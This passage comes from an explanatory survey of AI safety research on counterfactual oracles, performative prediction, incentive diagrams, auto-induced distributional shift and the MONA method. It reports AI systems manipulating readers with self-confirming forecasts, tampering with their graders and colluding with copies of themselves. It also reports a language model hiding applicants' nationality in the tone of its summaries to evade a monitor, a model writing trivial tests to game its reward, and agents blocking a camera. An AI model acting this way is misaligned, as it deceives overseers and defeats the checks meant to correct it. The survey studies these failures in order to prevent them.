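Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecasts, the companies earn profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people do read them, investors and customers react, and a company's profit becomes

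0.7 × base profit + 0.6 × predicted profit

The oracle is a small neural network that predicts a company's profit from its identity and learns only from erased episodes.

For a company with a base profit of 6, the trained oracle predicts 6. When people read this forecast, the company makes 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is 1.8 too low. A self-confirming forecast x satisfies x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives x = 10.5. An oracle scored on answers that people read would do best by predicting 10.5, and that forecast would raise the profit by 75% instead of 30%.

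The same formula gives the average error on read answers. A fully trained oracle predicts the base profit b for every company, and the actual profit is 1.3b, so the squared error is (0.3b)² = 0.09b². The squares of the whole numbers from 0 to 25 average 212.5, so the average squared error is about 19.1. That is a typical miss of 4.4, on base profits that average 12.5. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's plot, the error on erased answers goes to zero and the error on read answers stays above zero, as this calculation implies. They don't state the value at which the error on read answers settles.

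The deployment gap is therefore 19.1 in squared error, and more training can't reduce it. The oracle still changes the companies' profits, but it has no incentive to choose its forecasts for that effect.

*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) shows that the design doesn't need a reward. An ordinary program that predicts the next observation in a sequence can serve as the oracle if the record contains a marker for each erasure and the program always predicts as though the marker had just appeared. People can also compare its predictions with and without the marker, which would be 6 and 10.5 for the company above. The difference shows how much room there is for manipulation.

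### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers call a forecast performative if making it changes the outcome. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such forecasts. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. A performative forecast can also make the predicted outcome less likely. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) notes that when a prediction market makes an election result look inevitable, the favourite's supporters may stay at home. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), these effects occur whenever a model's predictions concern people.

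Perdomo and colleagues write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that result when people use that model. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest possible performative risk. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining it on those data changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ. In one version, the model gives heads a probability of 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.5 + μ + εθ, where ε is how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. The numbers below are for μ = ε = 0.2.

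| Model | θ | Forecast | True chance once people use the forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate if nobody reads it | μ | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | μ / (1 − ε) | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Performatively optimal | μ / (1 − 2ε) | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model has the smallest error even though its forecast is further from the coin's actual chance of heads than the other two. By exaggerating that chance, it makes the coin more lopsided, which makes the outcome easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the best-scoring forecast isn't honest, even if exactly one honest forecast exists. Because changing the formula isn't enough, designers have to change which cases they score.

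Retraining an oracle on answers that people have read leads toward the stable model. In the company experiment, such an oracle would first predict 6 and observe 7.8, then predict 7.8 and observe 8.9, and so on up to 10.5. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and small changes to the model have only small effects on the data. Otherwise it may not converge. For example, if the 0.6 in the profit formula were 1.2, the forecasts would grow without limit.

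*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains why an optimal model is usually much harder to find than a stable one. Researchers can check that a model is stable from the model and its data alone, but to confirm that it is optimal, they have to know how the world would respond to every other model. This difficulty gives some protection against an oracle that might manipulate people, though a very capable oracle could work out the responses for itself.

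*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), which credits Armstrong and O'Rourke with first raising the problem for oracles, proposes zero-sum competition among several forecasters as another remedy. If each of two forecasters receives its own score minus the other's, neither gains by making the outcome easier to predict, because that raises both scores equally. People can read all the answers, so nobody has to go without a forecast.

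### Which questions suit an unread answer

The counterfactual oracle is well suited to raising alarms. A hospital wants to know which patients will deteriorate if nobody warns the doctors, and it hopes that the warning will make the forecast wrong. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, call such a forecast the baseline predictor:

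E[Y | X, do(D = 0)]

Y is the outcome, X is what the hospital knows about the patient, and D = 0 means the forecast doesn't influence the outcome. The counterfactual oracle has the same target.

Boeken and colleagues also simulate what happens if the hospital retrains its alarm on ordinary records. The first alarm works, and the rate of bad outcomes falls from about one in two to about one in 33, so the high-risk patients look safe in the new records. The retrained alarm underestimates their risk, and the rate rises again.

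A stable forecast can lead to too little treatment. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat patients in proportion to their scores, a stable score might be 30%, because it prompts a mild treatment that lowers the actual risk to 30%. The patient then gets less treatment than a 50% risk would call for.

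A counterfactual oracle is a poor choice when people want to know what will happen after everyone has read its answer. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation system predicting the fastest way home from a concert. If an accident partly blocks the main road, a small country road may look faster until the whole crowd takes it. The oracle would keep recommending the country road, because that road is clear whenever nobody reads the recommendation.

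The automated scorer must also be able to settle the question. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an oracle will give a useful answer to "will this treatment work?" only if people test the treatment after an erasure. They would have to test it without having seen the forecast, even if the forecast was that the treatment would kill the patient. Chen and colleagues similarly showed, in a result cited in *Joint Scoring Rules*, that a decision maker can get accurate forecasts for every option only by choosing at random and giving each option some chance.

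Some questions don't require hiding the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, chooses from a short list of answers that people consider safe, and people read every answer it gives. This works if reading the answer doesn't change which one is best. For example, to decide which research project to fund, people can fund both the oracle's choice and one picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. The design works badly for predicting which share will rise most, because the oracle may be able to make a share rise by naming it.

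### Online learning on random cases

Dai argues in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that the design is close to ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns from questions paired with correct answers. Dai's version has four parts:

- The score is a simple measure of the distance between the oracle's answer and the correct one.
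- The oracle's answer has no influence on how the correct answer comes about. People may look at the question, but not at the oracle's answer.
- The oracle keeps learning while people use it, so it can adapt when conditions change.
- A random draw selects the episodes it learns from.

Dai takes the last part from Christiano's proposal of counterfactual oversight. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano describes a system that decides what to do in every case before a random draw selects a few cases for an evaluator to rate. The system learns to do what the evaluator would rate highly. Unlike the agents in the absent-supervisor gridworld, it can't tell in advance which cases will be rated. Christiano considers this a formal guarantee that the training cases don't differ noticeably from the rest, but expects less demanding methods to be good enough for most purposes.

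For an oracle, the guarantee covers the questions it receives and the answers it gives, but not what happens afterwards. In the company experiment, the network gives the same forecasts in both kinds of episode, but the forecasts are accurate only in the erased episodes.

Training on old records would be simpler, but Hudson and Treutlein explain in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that if no forecast affected the outcomes in those records, two different oracles fit them equally well. One predicts what will happen once people have read its forecast, and the other predicts what would happen if nobody read it. Randomly erasing forecasts during real use can distinguish the two, because when an erased forecast would have moved the market, only the second oracle is right.

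### How often to erase

Every erasure leaves somebody without an answer. But if erasures are rare, the oracle learns slowly. With an erasure probability of 1%, it gets on average one training example per hundred questions. Hudson and Treutlein count this among the design's main drawbacks.

A simplified example shows how to balance the two. Suppose people will ask 10,000 questions. Each erased answer costs 1, and after n erasures the errors in each later answer cost 100/n. If all the erasures come first, the total costs are:

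| Erased answers | Cost of going without answers | Cost of errors in the other answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,900 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 5,100 |

With 10,000 questions, the best choice is to erase 1,000 answers, or 10%. With a million questions, it would be best to erase 10,000 answers, or 1%, because more people benefit from each training example. A widely used oracle can therefore have a much lower erasure rate than a rarely used one.

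Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues study the same tradeoff in medicine. A holdout set is a group of patients for whom the hospital doesn't calculate a risk score, so that it can train the next version of the score on them. One example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Patients in the holdout set get the best care available without the score, but aspirin goes less reliably to those who need it. Patients who received a score and then no treatment aren't an adequate substitute for a holdout set.

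In their model, the risks drift over time and the hospital has to keep updating the score. They prove that with holdout sets of the right size, the total cost grows no faster than N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. With a thousand times as many patients, the cost would be about a hundred times as high. If the score stays biased, the total cost grows in proportion to N, because the bias adds some cost for every patient. They conclude that holdout sets seem ethically questionable but are often the more ethical choice, because they limit the harm from inaccurate scores to a small group. The argument is weaker for an oracle whose single most important answer, such as a warning of an epidemic, might be erased.

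A hospital can sometimes avoid hiding forecasts altogether. Boeken and colleagues show that it can estimate the baseline risk from records made while the alarm was in use if it also has data on everything through which the alarm affects patients. Suppose the alarm affects patients only by changing who gets treatment. If similar patients in these records have a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and older records show that doctors used to treat 20% of them, the baseline risk is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. This is a form of the off-policy evaluation that designers can use for interrupted robots, and it fails in the same way if the records omit something important. Boeken and colleagues prove that without such extra data, only randomized experiments can determine the baseline risk.

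### Zero reward or no update

Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula gives the oracle a reward of 0 whenever people read its answer. If the oracle already knows how each answer would score, this has the same effect as leaving those episodes out, because every answer gets the same 0. But an oracle that is still learning by trial and error may draw the wrong conclusion from the 0.

Suppose the score is the negative squared error, the erasure probability is 1%, and the oracle keeps an average reward for each answer it has tried. A good answer may have earned −4 during an erasure. A bad answer given 50 times has a 61% chance of never having coincided with an erasure, in which case its average is exactly 0, the best possible score. The oracle will then prefer the bad answer until an erasure reveals its error. Even after many trials, the zeros from episodes without erasures shrink the differences between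 the answers' averages by a factor of 100, making them harder to detect.

Skipping the update whenever someone reads the answer avoids both problems. The training program then either compares −4 with the bad answer's real score or has no data on the bad answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke did this in their experiment, where the network received no feedback from episodes without an erasure.

### Asking again after an erasure

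When an erasure hides an answer, people will be tempted to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this, even if they ask a different oracle. Suppose an erasure hides the forecast for the company with a base profit of 6. Its owner asks a second oracle, which also predicts 6, and people read this forecast. The company makes 7.8, and the automated system scores the first oracle against that profit.

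The first oracle learns to predict E(F | E₁), the outcome when its own answer stays hidden, but people wanted E(F | E₁, E₂), the outcome when both answers stay hidden. If the same network gives both answers and keeps training on such cases, its forecast rises from 6 to 7.8, then 8.9, then 9.5. It approaches the self-confirming forecast of 10.5, even though each training example comes from an answer that nobody read.

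One option is to let people ask again but train the oracle only when all its answers on the subject stayed hidden. With an erasure probability of 1% and three attempts, this would happen once in a million times, leaving almost nothing to learn from. Enforcing the ban is more practical, but Hudson and Treutlein doubt that operators would keep to it, since they could rephrase the question or split it into parts. Answers to different questions can also be logically connected. For example, a forecast of a supplier's orders could reveal much of the hidden forecast for its main customer. Operators would therefore have to block whole subjects after an erasure, not just the exact question.

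### Several oracles at once

A ban within one company doesn't affect oracles at other companies. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its own forecast but people still saw the other's.

The company formula shows where this can lead. Suppose investors respond to the average of the published forecasts. When an erasure hides the first oracle's forecast x₁, they see only the second oracle's forecast x₂, and the reverse is true when an erasure hides x₂. For the company with a base profit of 6, the oracles therefore learn to satisfy

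x₁ = 4.2 + 0.6x₂

x₂ = 4.2 + 0.6x₁

The only solution is x₁ = x₂ = 10.5. Both oracles give the self-confirming forecast, although neither learns from an episode in which people read its own answer. A commenter on Dai's post makes the same point about groups that independently build oracles to predict the stock market.

The commenter also suggests fixing this by having all the groups use the same random draw, so that an erasure hides every forecast at once. Both oracles would then learn to predict 6. Competing groups would have to cooperate, and one group that refuses can spoil the training data of the rest. Independent draws are no substitute, because with three oracles and a 1% chance of erasure for each, all the forecasts are hidden together only one time in a million.

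Hudson and Treutlein consider asking instead for a forecast of a world in which the oracle doesn't exist. But people in that world would still want an answer and might build another oracle to get one, so the forecast would have to describe a world in which nobody can build an oracle. Hudson and Treutlein know of no way to train an oracle to forecast such a world, since no random draw can produce one. For some questions, that world would also be too different from the real one for the forecast to be useful.

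### Harmful answers found by chance

The design removes the reward for a manipulative answer, but the oracle can still produce one by accident. This matters most early in training, when the answers are still poor. With an erasure probability of 1%, people read an average of 99 answers before the first erasure. Dai warns that an oracle may also perform very badly, possibly harmfully, while it adjusts to new conditions.

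The usual reply is that nothing pushes the oracle toward such answers, and that a random string of letters is extremely unlikely to form a persuasive message. This is convincing for an oracle that outputs a number, but less so for one that starts out as a language model, because its unguided output is already fluent text and can persuade people without any training to do so. Designers can reduce the risk by training the oracle on old records before anyone relies on it and by keeping its answers short, such as a three-digit profit forecast, which has only a thousand possible values.

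Christiano's guarantee gives only limited protection here. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, so is one erased answer in 10,000, and training will eventually correct the fault. But 99 times out of 100, people will read a harmful answer before training has scored one.

### An oracle that reasons about its copies

The argument for honesty also assumes that an oracle considers only what its own answer causes. Suppose two similar oracles predict prices, one for wheat and the other for copper. Each could add a message to its answer that persuades readers to fix the other commodity's price at an agreed number. The message would not improve its sender's score, but it would improve the other oracle's score whenever an erasure hid that oracle's answer.

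In this invented example, an honest forecast has an average squared error of 4, adding the message increases the sender's error by 1, and a fixed price is perfectly predictable. Each oracle has a separate 1% chance of erasure. The table gives the wheat oracle's average score in the episodes where an erasure hides its answer.

| | Copper oracle is honest | Copper oracle adds the message |
|---|---|---|
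| Wheat oracle is honest | −4 | −0.04 |
| Wheat oracle adds the message | −5 | −1.04 |

The wheat oracle scores 1 point higher by being honest, whatever the copper oracle does. An oracle that considers only the effects of its own choice therefore leaves the message out. But if the wheat oracle reasons that a similar system will reach the same decision, it compares −4 if both leave the message out with −1.04 if both add it, and so it adds the message. Hudson and Treutlein call the first kind of oracle causal and the second acausal. They hope that training will produce causal oracles by default, but point out that a clever acausal oracle would behave identically on the training examples, so good scores wouldn't show which kind the designers had.

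A shared random draw also helps here, because if an erasure always hides both answers, neither oracle can benefit from the other's message, and both kinds of reasoning favour honesty. But the designers would have to include in the draw every oracle that theirs might cooperate with, and an oracle that suspects there are others might still add the message.

Another commenter on Dai's post describes an oracle that cares only about its score on the current question but isn't sure which copy of itself it is. It might give an answer that leads people to run many copies under easy conditions, because it would then probably be one of them. The commenter accepts that training would penalize this behaviour wherever it appeared, so the danger is limited to an oracle that behaves this way only outside the situations it trained on.

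## When an agent still gains by steering its evaluation

Hiding an oracle's answers removes what it could gain by influencing its readers. It might still gain in other ways, such as tampering with the program that scores it. Designers can look for these other ways by drawing a diagram of everything that affects the score.

### Following the arrows

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams for this purpose. Such a diagram contains the agent's decision, its score and other variables, and an arrow means that one thing directly affects another. One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The choice of posts affects the clicks directly, but it also changes the user's opinions, which affect the clicks too:

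posts → clicks

posts → opinions → clicks

We can test for an incentive to influence opinions by supposing that a different choice of posts could change the opinions and nothing else. If this would change the expected score under every optimal policy, the agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on opinions. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the score. When there is such a path, whether the agent has the incentive depends on the numbers in the model.

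Suppose the system shows a user ten posts. The user clicks on half of all sports posts. At first the user clicks on only 30% of political posts, but the first one makes the user angry, and an angry user clicks on 80% of political posts. Ten sports posts earn 5 clicks on average, while ten political posts earn 0.3 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.5, so the system gains by making the user angry.

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Ten political posts are then worth 3 and ten sports posts are still worth 5, so the system recommends sports. Political posts would still make the user angry, but the anger would not affect the score. In the idealized episode, reading posts changes nobody's opinions.

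In the diagram of a counterfactual oracle, an erasure removes an earlier arrow, the one from the answer to its readers.

The test needs only the arrows, so designers can apply it before they know any quantities. But it doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and it fails if they leave out an arrow.

### Keeping one part of the world out of the score

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops this idea into a general training method. The method is meant for "delicate" parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, which are hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action.

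A path-specific objective scores an action a by the return it would bring if the delicate part, Z, developed as it would have after some default action. Designers can estimate that development by simulating a policy they trust, writing down a rule for how Z usually changes, or assuming that Z stays as it is now. When effects take more than one step, designers can't compute the score from experiments without a simulation or further assumptions, because no real trial combines the consequences of action a with a Z that the action didn't affect.

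In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path takes too long and earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. A path-specific objective calculates reward as if the person stayed in their current position, so the short path is worth nothing even after a push, and the agent takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, their current position changes and the agent takes the short path.

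This agent has no reason to push anyone, but also no reason to help the person out of the water. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require Z to be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at Z are unlikely to do it much harm. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They know of no general way to prove that something is stable.

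### A grader that the agent can alter

Diagrams of an oracle usually leave out the computer that calculates its score. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai originally argued that an oracle can't cheat if only an automated system sees its answer during training and just measures the distance to the correct answer (the label). Alex Turner objected in the comments that the oracle might find a way to affect the physical machine that does the measuring. Turner wrote that making the machine hard to hack has the same weakness as locking up a dangerous system, because the system is still looking for ways to do harm.

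Dai replied that the risk should at least be much smaller if the program stores the answer in a memory buffer and compares it with a label that people produced independently. Christiano instead argued to Turner that gradient descent wouldn't train the oracle to hack the grader. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, calculates how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly, then adjusts them all to reduce the error. For an oracle, that calculation uses the distance formula, which contains no term for a hacked computer.

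This reply depends on the training method. If a reinforcement learner happens to find a way to corrupt the grader, training reinforces that behavior, as it did with the bucket in the tomato gridworld.

Christiano therefore saw Turner's worry as a problem of inner alignment, which is the problem of getting a trained model to pursue the objective it was trained on. Dai worked out what this would require. At least three aims fit the training data equally well, but they lead to different behaviour once the oracle can affect its surroundings:

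| What the oracle tries to minimize | Gains by hacking the grader | Gains by changing the label |
|---|---|---|
| The error that the computer reports | Yes | Yes |
| The real distance between answer and label | No | Yes |
| That distance, treating the label as beyond its influence | No | No |

Only the third oracle is safe, and it has to ignore an influence that it may have. Dai called this a rather unnatural kind of agent and doubted that training would reliably produce it. Q-learning ignores interruptions because its update rule includes a similar false assumption. A large network would have to learn such an assumption from examples that don't distinguish it from the alternatives.

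### Labels that already contain the agent's influence

An agent's influence can also affect its score through the training data. Everitt and colleagues warn that their recommender is safe only if the click model predicts what the original user would do. If the designers train that model on people who have already seen many political posts, it will predict an 80% click rate for politics. Ten political posts then score 8 and ten sports posts score 5, so the system recommends politics again. To prevent this, the designers could train the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it on its own.

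Dai's post describes a case where an oracle predicts that a hostile agent, such as an unfriendly government or another AI system, may control its scoring by the time the label arrives. The oracle's best answer is then whatever that agent will reward. Erasing the answer doesn't help, because the hostile agent can supply a false label even if nobody has read the answer. Questions that take years to settle would be more exposed to this than questions about tomorrow's weather.

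### Which answers get scored

Christiano's guarantee for randomly chosen cases requires that the learner can't predict the choice. Suppose the operators of an oracle erase every hundredth answer. An oracle that keeps count could be accurate on those and give any answer at all on the other 99, and training would never correct it. Christiano mentions in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that operators could rule this out with a cryptographically secure random number generator.

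A predictor may not need to guess which of its forecasts will be checked if it can decide that itself. People often ask for a forecast of each available plan and then carry out the most promising one. They can check only that plan's forecast, because the other plans are never carried out.

*Joint Scoring Rules* illustrates the problem with an example from Othman and Sandholm. A person wants to choose whichever of two plans is more likely to succeed. Plan 1 succeeds half the time and plan 2 a quarter of the time. The predictor's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

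| Forecast for plan 1 | Forecast for plan 2 | Plan chosen | Predictor's average score | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | 1 | −0.69 | 50% |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | 2 | −0.56 | 25% |

The predictor gains by underrating plan 1 because plan 2's outcome is more predictable. Comparing forecasts with results can't expose the false forecast, since only the forecast for the chosen plan gets checked, and that one is true. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the person always picks the plan with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this with a single predictor. The person could instead let the predictor choose the plan and reward it according to how good the outcome is, but would then have to specify exactly what "good" means.

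Hudson's remedy is again zero-sum competition, which scores each predictor only on its lead over its rivals. For each plan, the person believes the most favourable forecast. If two predictors both give plan 1 a 20% chance, the person chooses plan 2 and each predictor gets 0. If one of them switches to the true 50%, the person chooses plan 1. The honest predictor then averages −0.69 before the rival's score is subtracted, and the other averages −0.92, so their final scores average 0.22 and −0.22. A predictor that exaggerates plan 2's chance to 90% gets it chosen, but then averages 1.19 less than an honest rival.

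Hudson proves that whenever no predictor can gain by changing its forecasts, the person chooses the best plan and every forecast for that plan is true. Among scoring rules that treat all plans, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum ones achieve this. Forecasts for the other plans may be somewhat wrong, since nobody checks them. To make those accurate too, the person can choose at random, but only among plans they would accept. With many plans, the person can compare one half with the other and keep halving, which takes about ten rounds for a thousand plans.

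In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, predictors trained with the ordinary score became more accurate about the chosen action by steering the user toward actions with predictable outcomes. Their accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell sharply, and the user's benefit levelled off. With the zero-sum score, both kept rising. Zero-sum training also reduced steering in predictors that had already learned it. The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. In practice, a predictor with private information might be able to mislead the user without its rival noticing, although predictors that disagreed in the simulation still became more honest.

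### Gains that arrive after the episode

An agent can also accept a lower score in one episode to make later ones easier. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that change the data they will see later. It calls an incentive hidden if the learner doesn't act on it, and uses two small tests to find which training methods keep it hidden.

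In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes that prediction worse but makes the other number easier to predict next time. In the second, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

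Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next one by 1. An agent that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The discount factor is 0, so the agent should ignore the next reward and defect. It fails the test if it cooperates.

Learners trained with ordinary gradient methods almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations trained this way often failed the tests. Each learner's update rule still didn't account for the future, but the copying step favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier moves.

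Q-learning failed without any copying, continuing to cooperate 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that mostly repeats its previous move usually gets −0.5 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates, so cooperating can look just as good. The convergence theorem for Q-learning doesn't cover this test, because the agent can't see its previous move, which is part of the state.

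Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this with "context swapping", in which the learners rotate through copies of the environment so that one learner's sacrifice benefits the next learner. This reduced the failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in small populations with frequent copying, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The third experiment simulates a news service. Users become more interested in the topics they see, and those who like their recommendations visit more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders from population-based training caused more change than equally accurate ones from ordinary training. Context swapping didn't work well here.

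Farquhar and colleagues reran this simulation with path-specific objectives. They changed only the score that decides which recommenders to copy, calculating it as if the recommendations hadn't altered the users' interests. All three ways of estimating those interests slowed the drift without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and they added less than 15% to the training time. But even a recommender that picked topics at random caused some drift, because the simulated users come to like whatever they see, which means their interests aren't stable in the sense that the method requires.

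### Whether gradient descent produces farsighted agents

The comments on Dai's post also discuss whether an oracle would come to care about later episodes. A commenter, Ofer, imagined a training method that randomizes the whole network after every failure and leaves it unchanged after every success. If this ran long enough, the surviving network would be one that succeeds in every future episode, perhaps by making those episodes easy. Dai replied that gradient descent is different because each update reduces the error in the current episode, which moves the network away from sacrificing current performance for later episodes. Ofer accepted this for gradient descent but thought the original argument might still apply to evolutionary methods.

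Christiano agreed that Ofer's method selects for such behaviour, since any network that lasts a long time must have done well in later episodes. He said most common algorithms are known to converge, at least roughly, to the best score within each episode. But he knew of no mechanical test for this property, so someone has to argue it for each algorithm.

Evan Hubinger distinguished two ways a farsighted agent could arise. Population-based training rewards success across episodes, so the objective itself favors farsightedness. Ordinary training might also produce farsighted agents because they are simpler or easier to find, which Hubinger considered quite plausible. Dai doubted this, arguing that if some of the network's parameters control how far ahead it looks, gradient descent should keep reducing them until the agent considers only the current episode.

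Hubinger answered that reinforcement learning usually discounts rewards at each step of an episode and ignores any that come after it ends. An agent in the real world, where one episode runs into the next, might naturally keep discounting past that artificial boundary. Dai pointed out that an oracle gives a single answer, so it has no steps to discount, and suggested using a discount factor of 0 for other agents too.

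Much of the disagreement depends on how often training punishes farsightedness. Gradient descent corrects an oracle that gives worse answers now in order to gain later. But an oracle that never gets the chance to do this during training answers as well as a shortsighted one, so there is nothing to correct. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues support Hubinger's point about population-based training. They provide little evidence about the second way, because the agent in the prisoner's dilemma was a single number that set its probability of defecting, which is too simple to contain a goal. Dai concluded that inner alignment can fail in so many ways that researchers should probably try to solve it in general instead of blocking the failures one by one.

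### An overseer's forecast in place of the outcome

On its own, a myopic agent is no use for a task with several steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the agent shortsighted and have an overseer look ahead for it. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step the agent maximizes

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward for action a in state s. The second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. Because the second term is an estimate, what actually happens later doesn't affect the agent's score for this step.

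MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers wouldn't want. In a causal influence diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, paths run from each action through all later states to all later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA leaves the agent with an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. The agent may still try to mislead the overseer about its current action, but it gains nothing by preparing to deceive the overseer later.

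Hudson's corrigibility transformation also makes the agent myopic, but its critic learns from what actually happened. If a trick raised the return in the past, the critic predicts a high value for setting it up again.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards. The first two environments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash.

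In the first environment, the model writes ten tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. It earns a reward for correct tests, even if they cover little of the task, and another for the share of tests its program passes. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it. They think this instruction affected how it explored.

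In the second environment, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, the right decision matches the applicant's nationality in all cases and their cash flow in 70% of cases.

Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide an applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, the model praised her very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it stressed how little money she had left. The model scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, while its average monitor penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. With MONA, it reached roughly the best score possible without that knowledge, and changing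 the nationality made no difference.

The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it favored mentioning nationality. The model still hid nationality. They attribute this to a reluctance to mention it that predated this training, so the hiding probably wasn't a response to the monitor.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a gridworld with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent can earn twice as much by first blocking the camera with a box. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's forecasts, the MONA agent had to plan a few steps ahead itself to do the task. Even with a lot of noise, there was a planning distance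 at which it could do the task without learning to block the camera.

### Forecasts that depend on outcomes

MONA's protection depends on where the forecasts come from. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues also tried calculating the approval by passing each summary to a fixed copy of the model and scoring the decision it made. The model again learned to hide the nationality in its tone, because this influenced the copy. They rank the ways of producing a forecast from safest to least safe:

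| How the overseer arrives at the forecast | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how the overseer would finish the task after this action | Rejects good actions that the overseer couldn't follow up |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The agent may mislead the overseer about the action |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Traders may foresee a successful trick and rate it highly |
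| Finishes the task personally in a simulator | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing the trick |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | The agent can use any trick that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in reality | The same as ordinary training |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases and used it for the main experiments. Apart from the loan test, they support the ranking only by argument. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) takes up this open question by reproducing the gridworld and studying learned approval.

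MONA also does not prevent tricks that fit into one step. In the programming environment, the model could still write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Designers can make the steps short enough for an overseer to judge each one, but nobody knows how short they would need to be for a very capable agent.

MONA limits an agent's performance because the agent learns only plans whose value the overseer can see. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have given the move a low forecast, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, when people could still notice and correct most reward hacking. They developed it for agents whose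 plans are too hard for people to check, so people may be unable to tell a brilliant move from a harmful one.

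## Interruption in the training and testing of language-model agents

Developers now train language-model agents by reinforcement learning on long tasks, such as fixing a bug in a large program. The agent reads the task, then repeatedly writes a command and reads the result until it submits its work. Many attempts stop earlier because they reach a limit on length or time, or because the training system needs the computers for something else. The score for such an attempt resembles the score for an idealized episode only if the training program treats the attempt as though it had continued.

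### One score at the end

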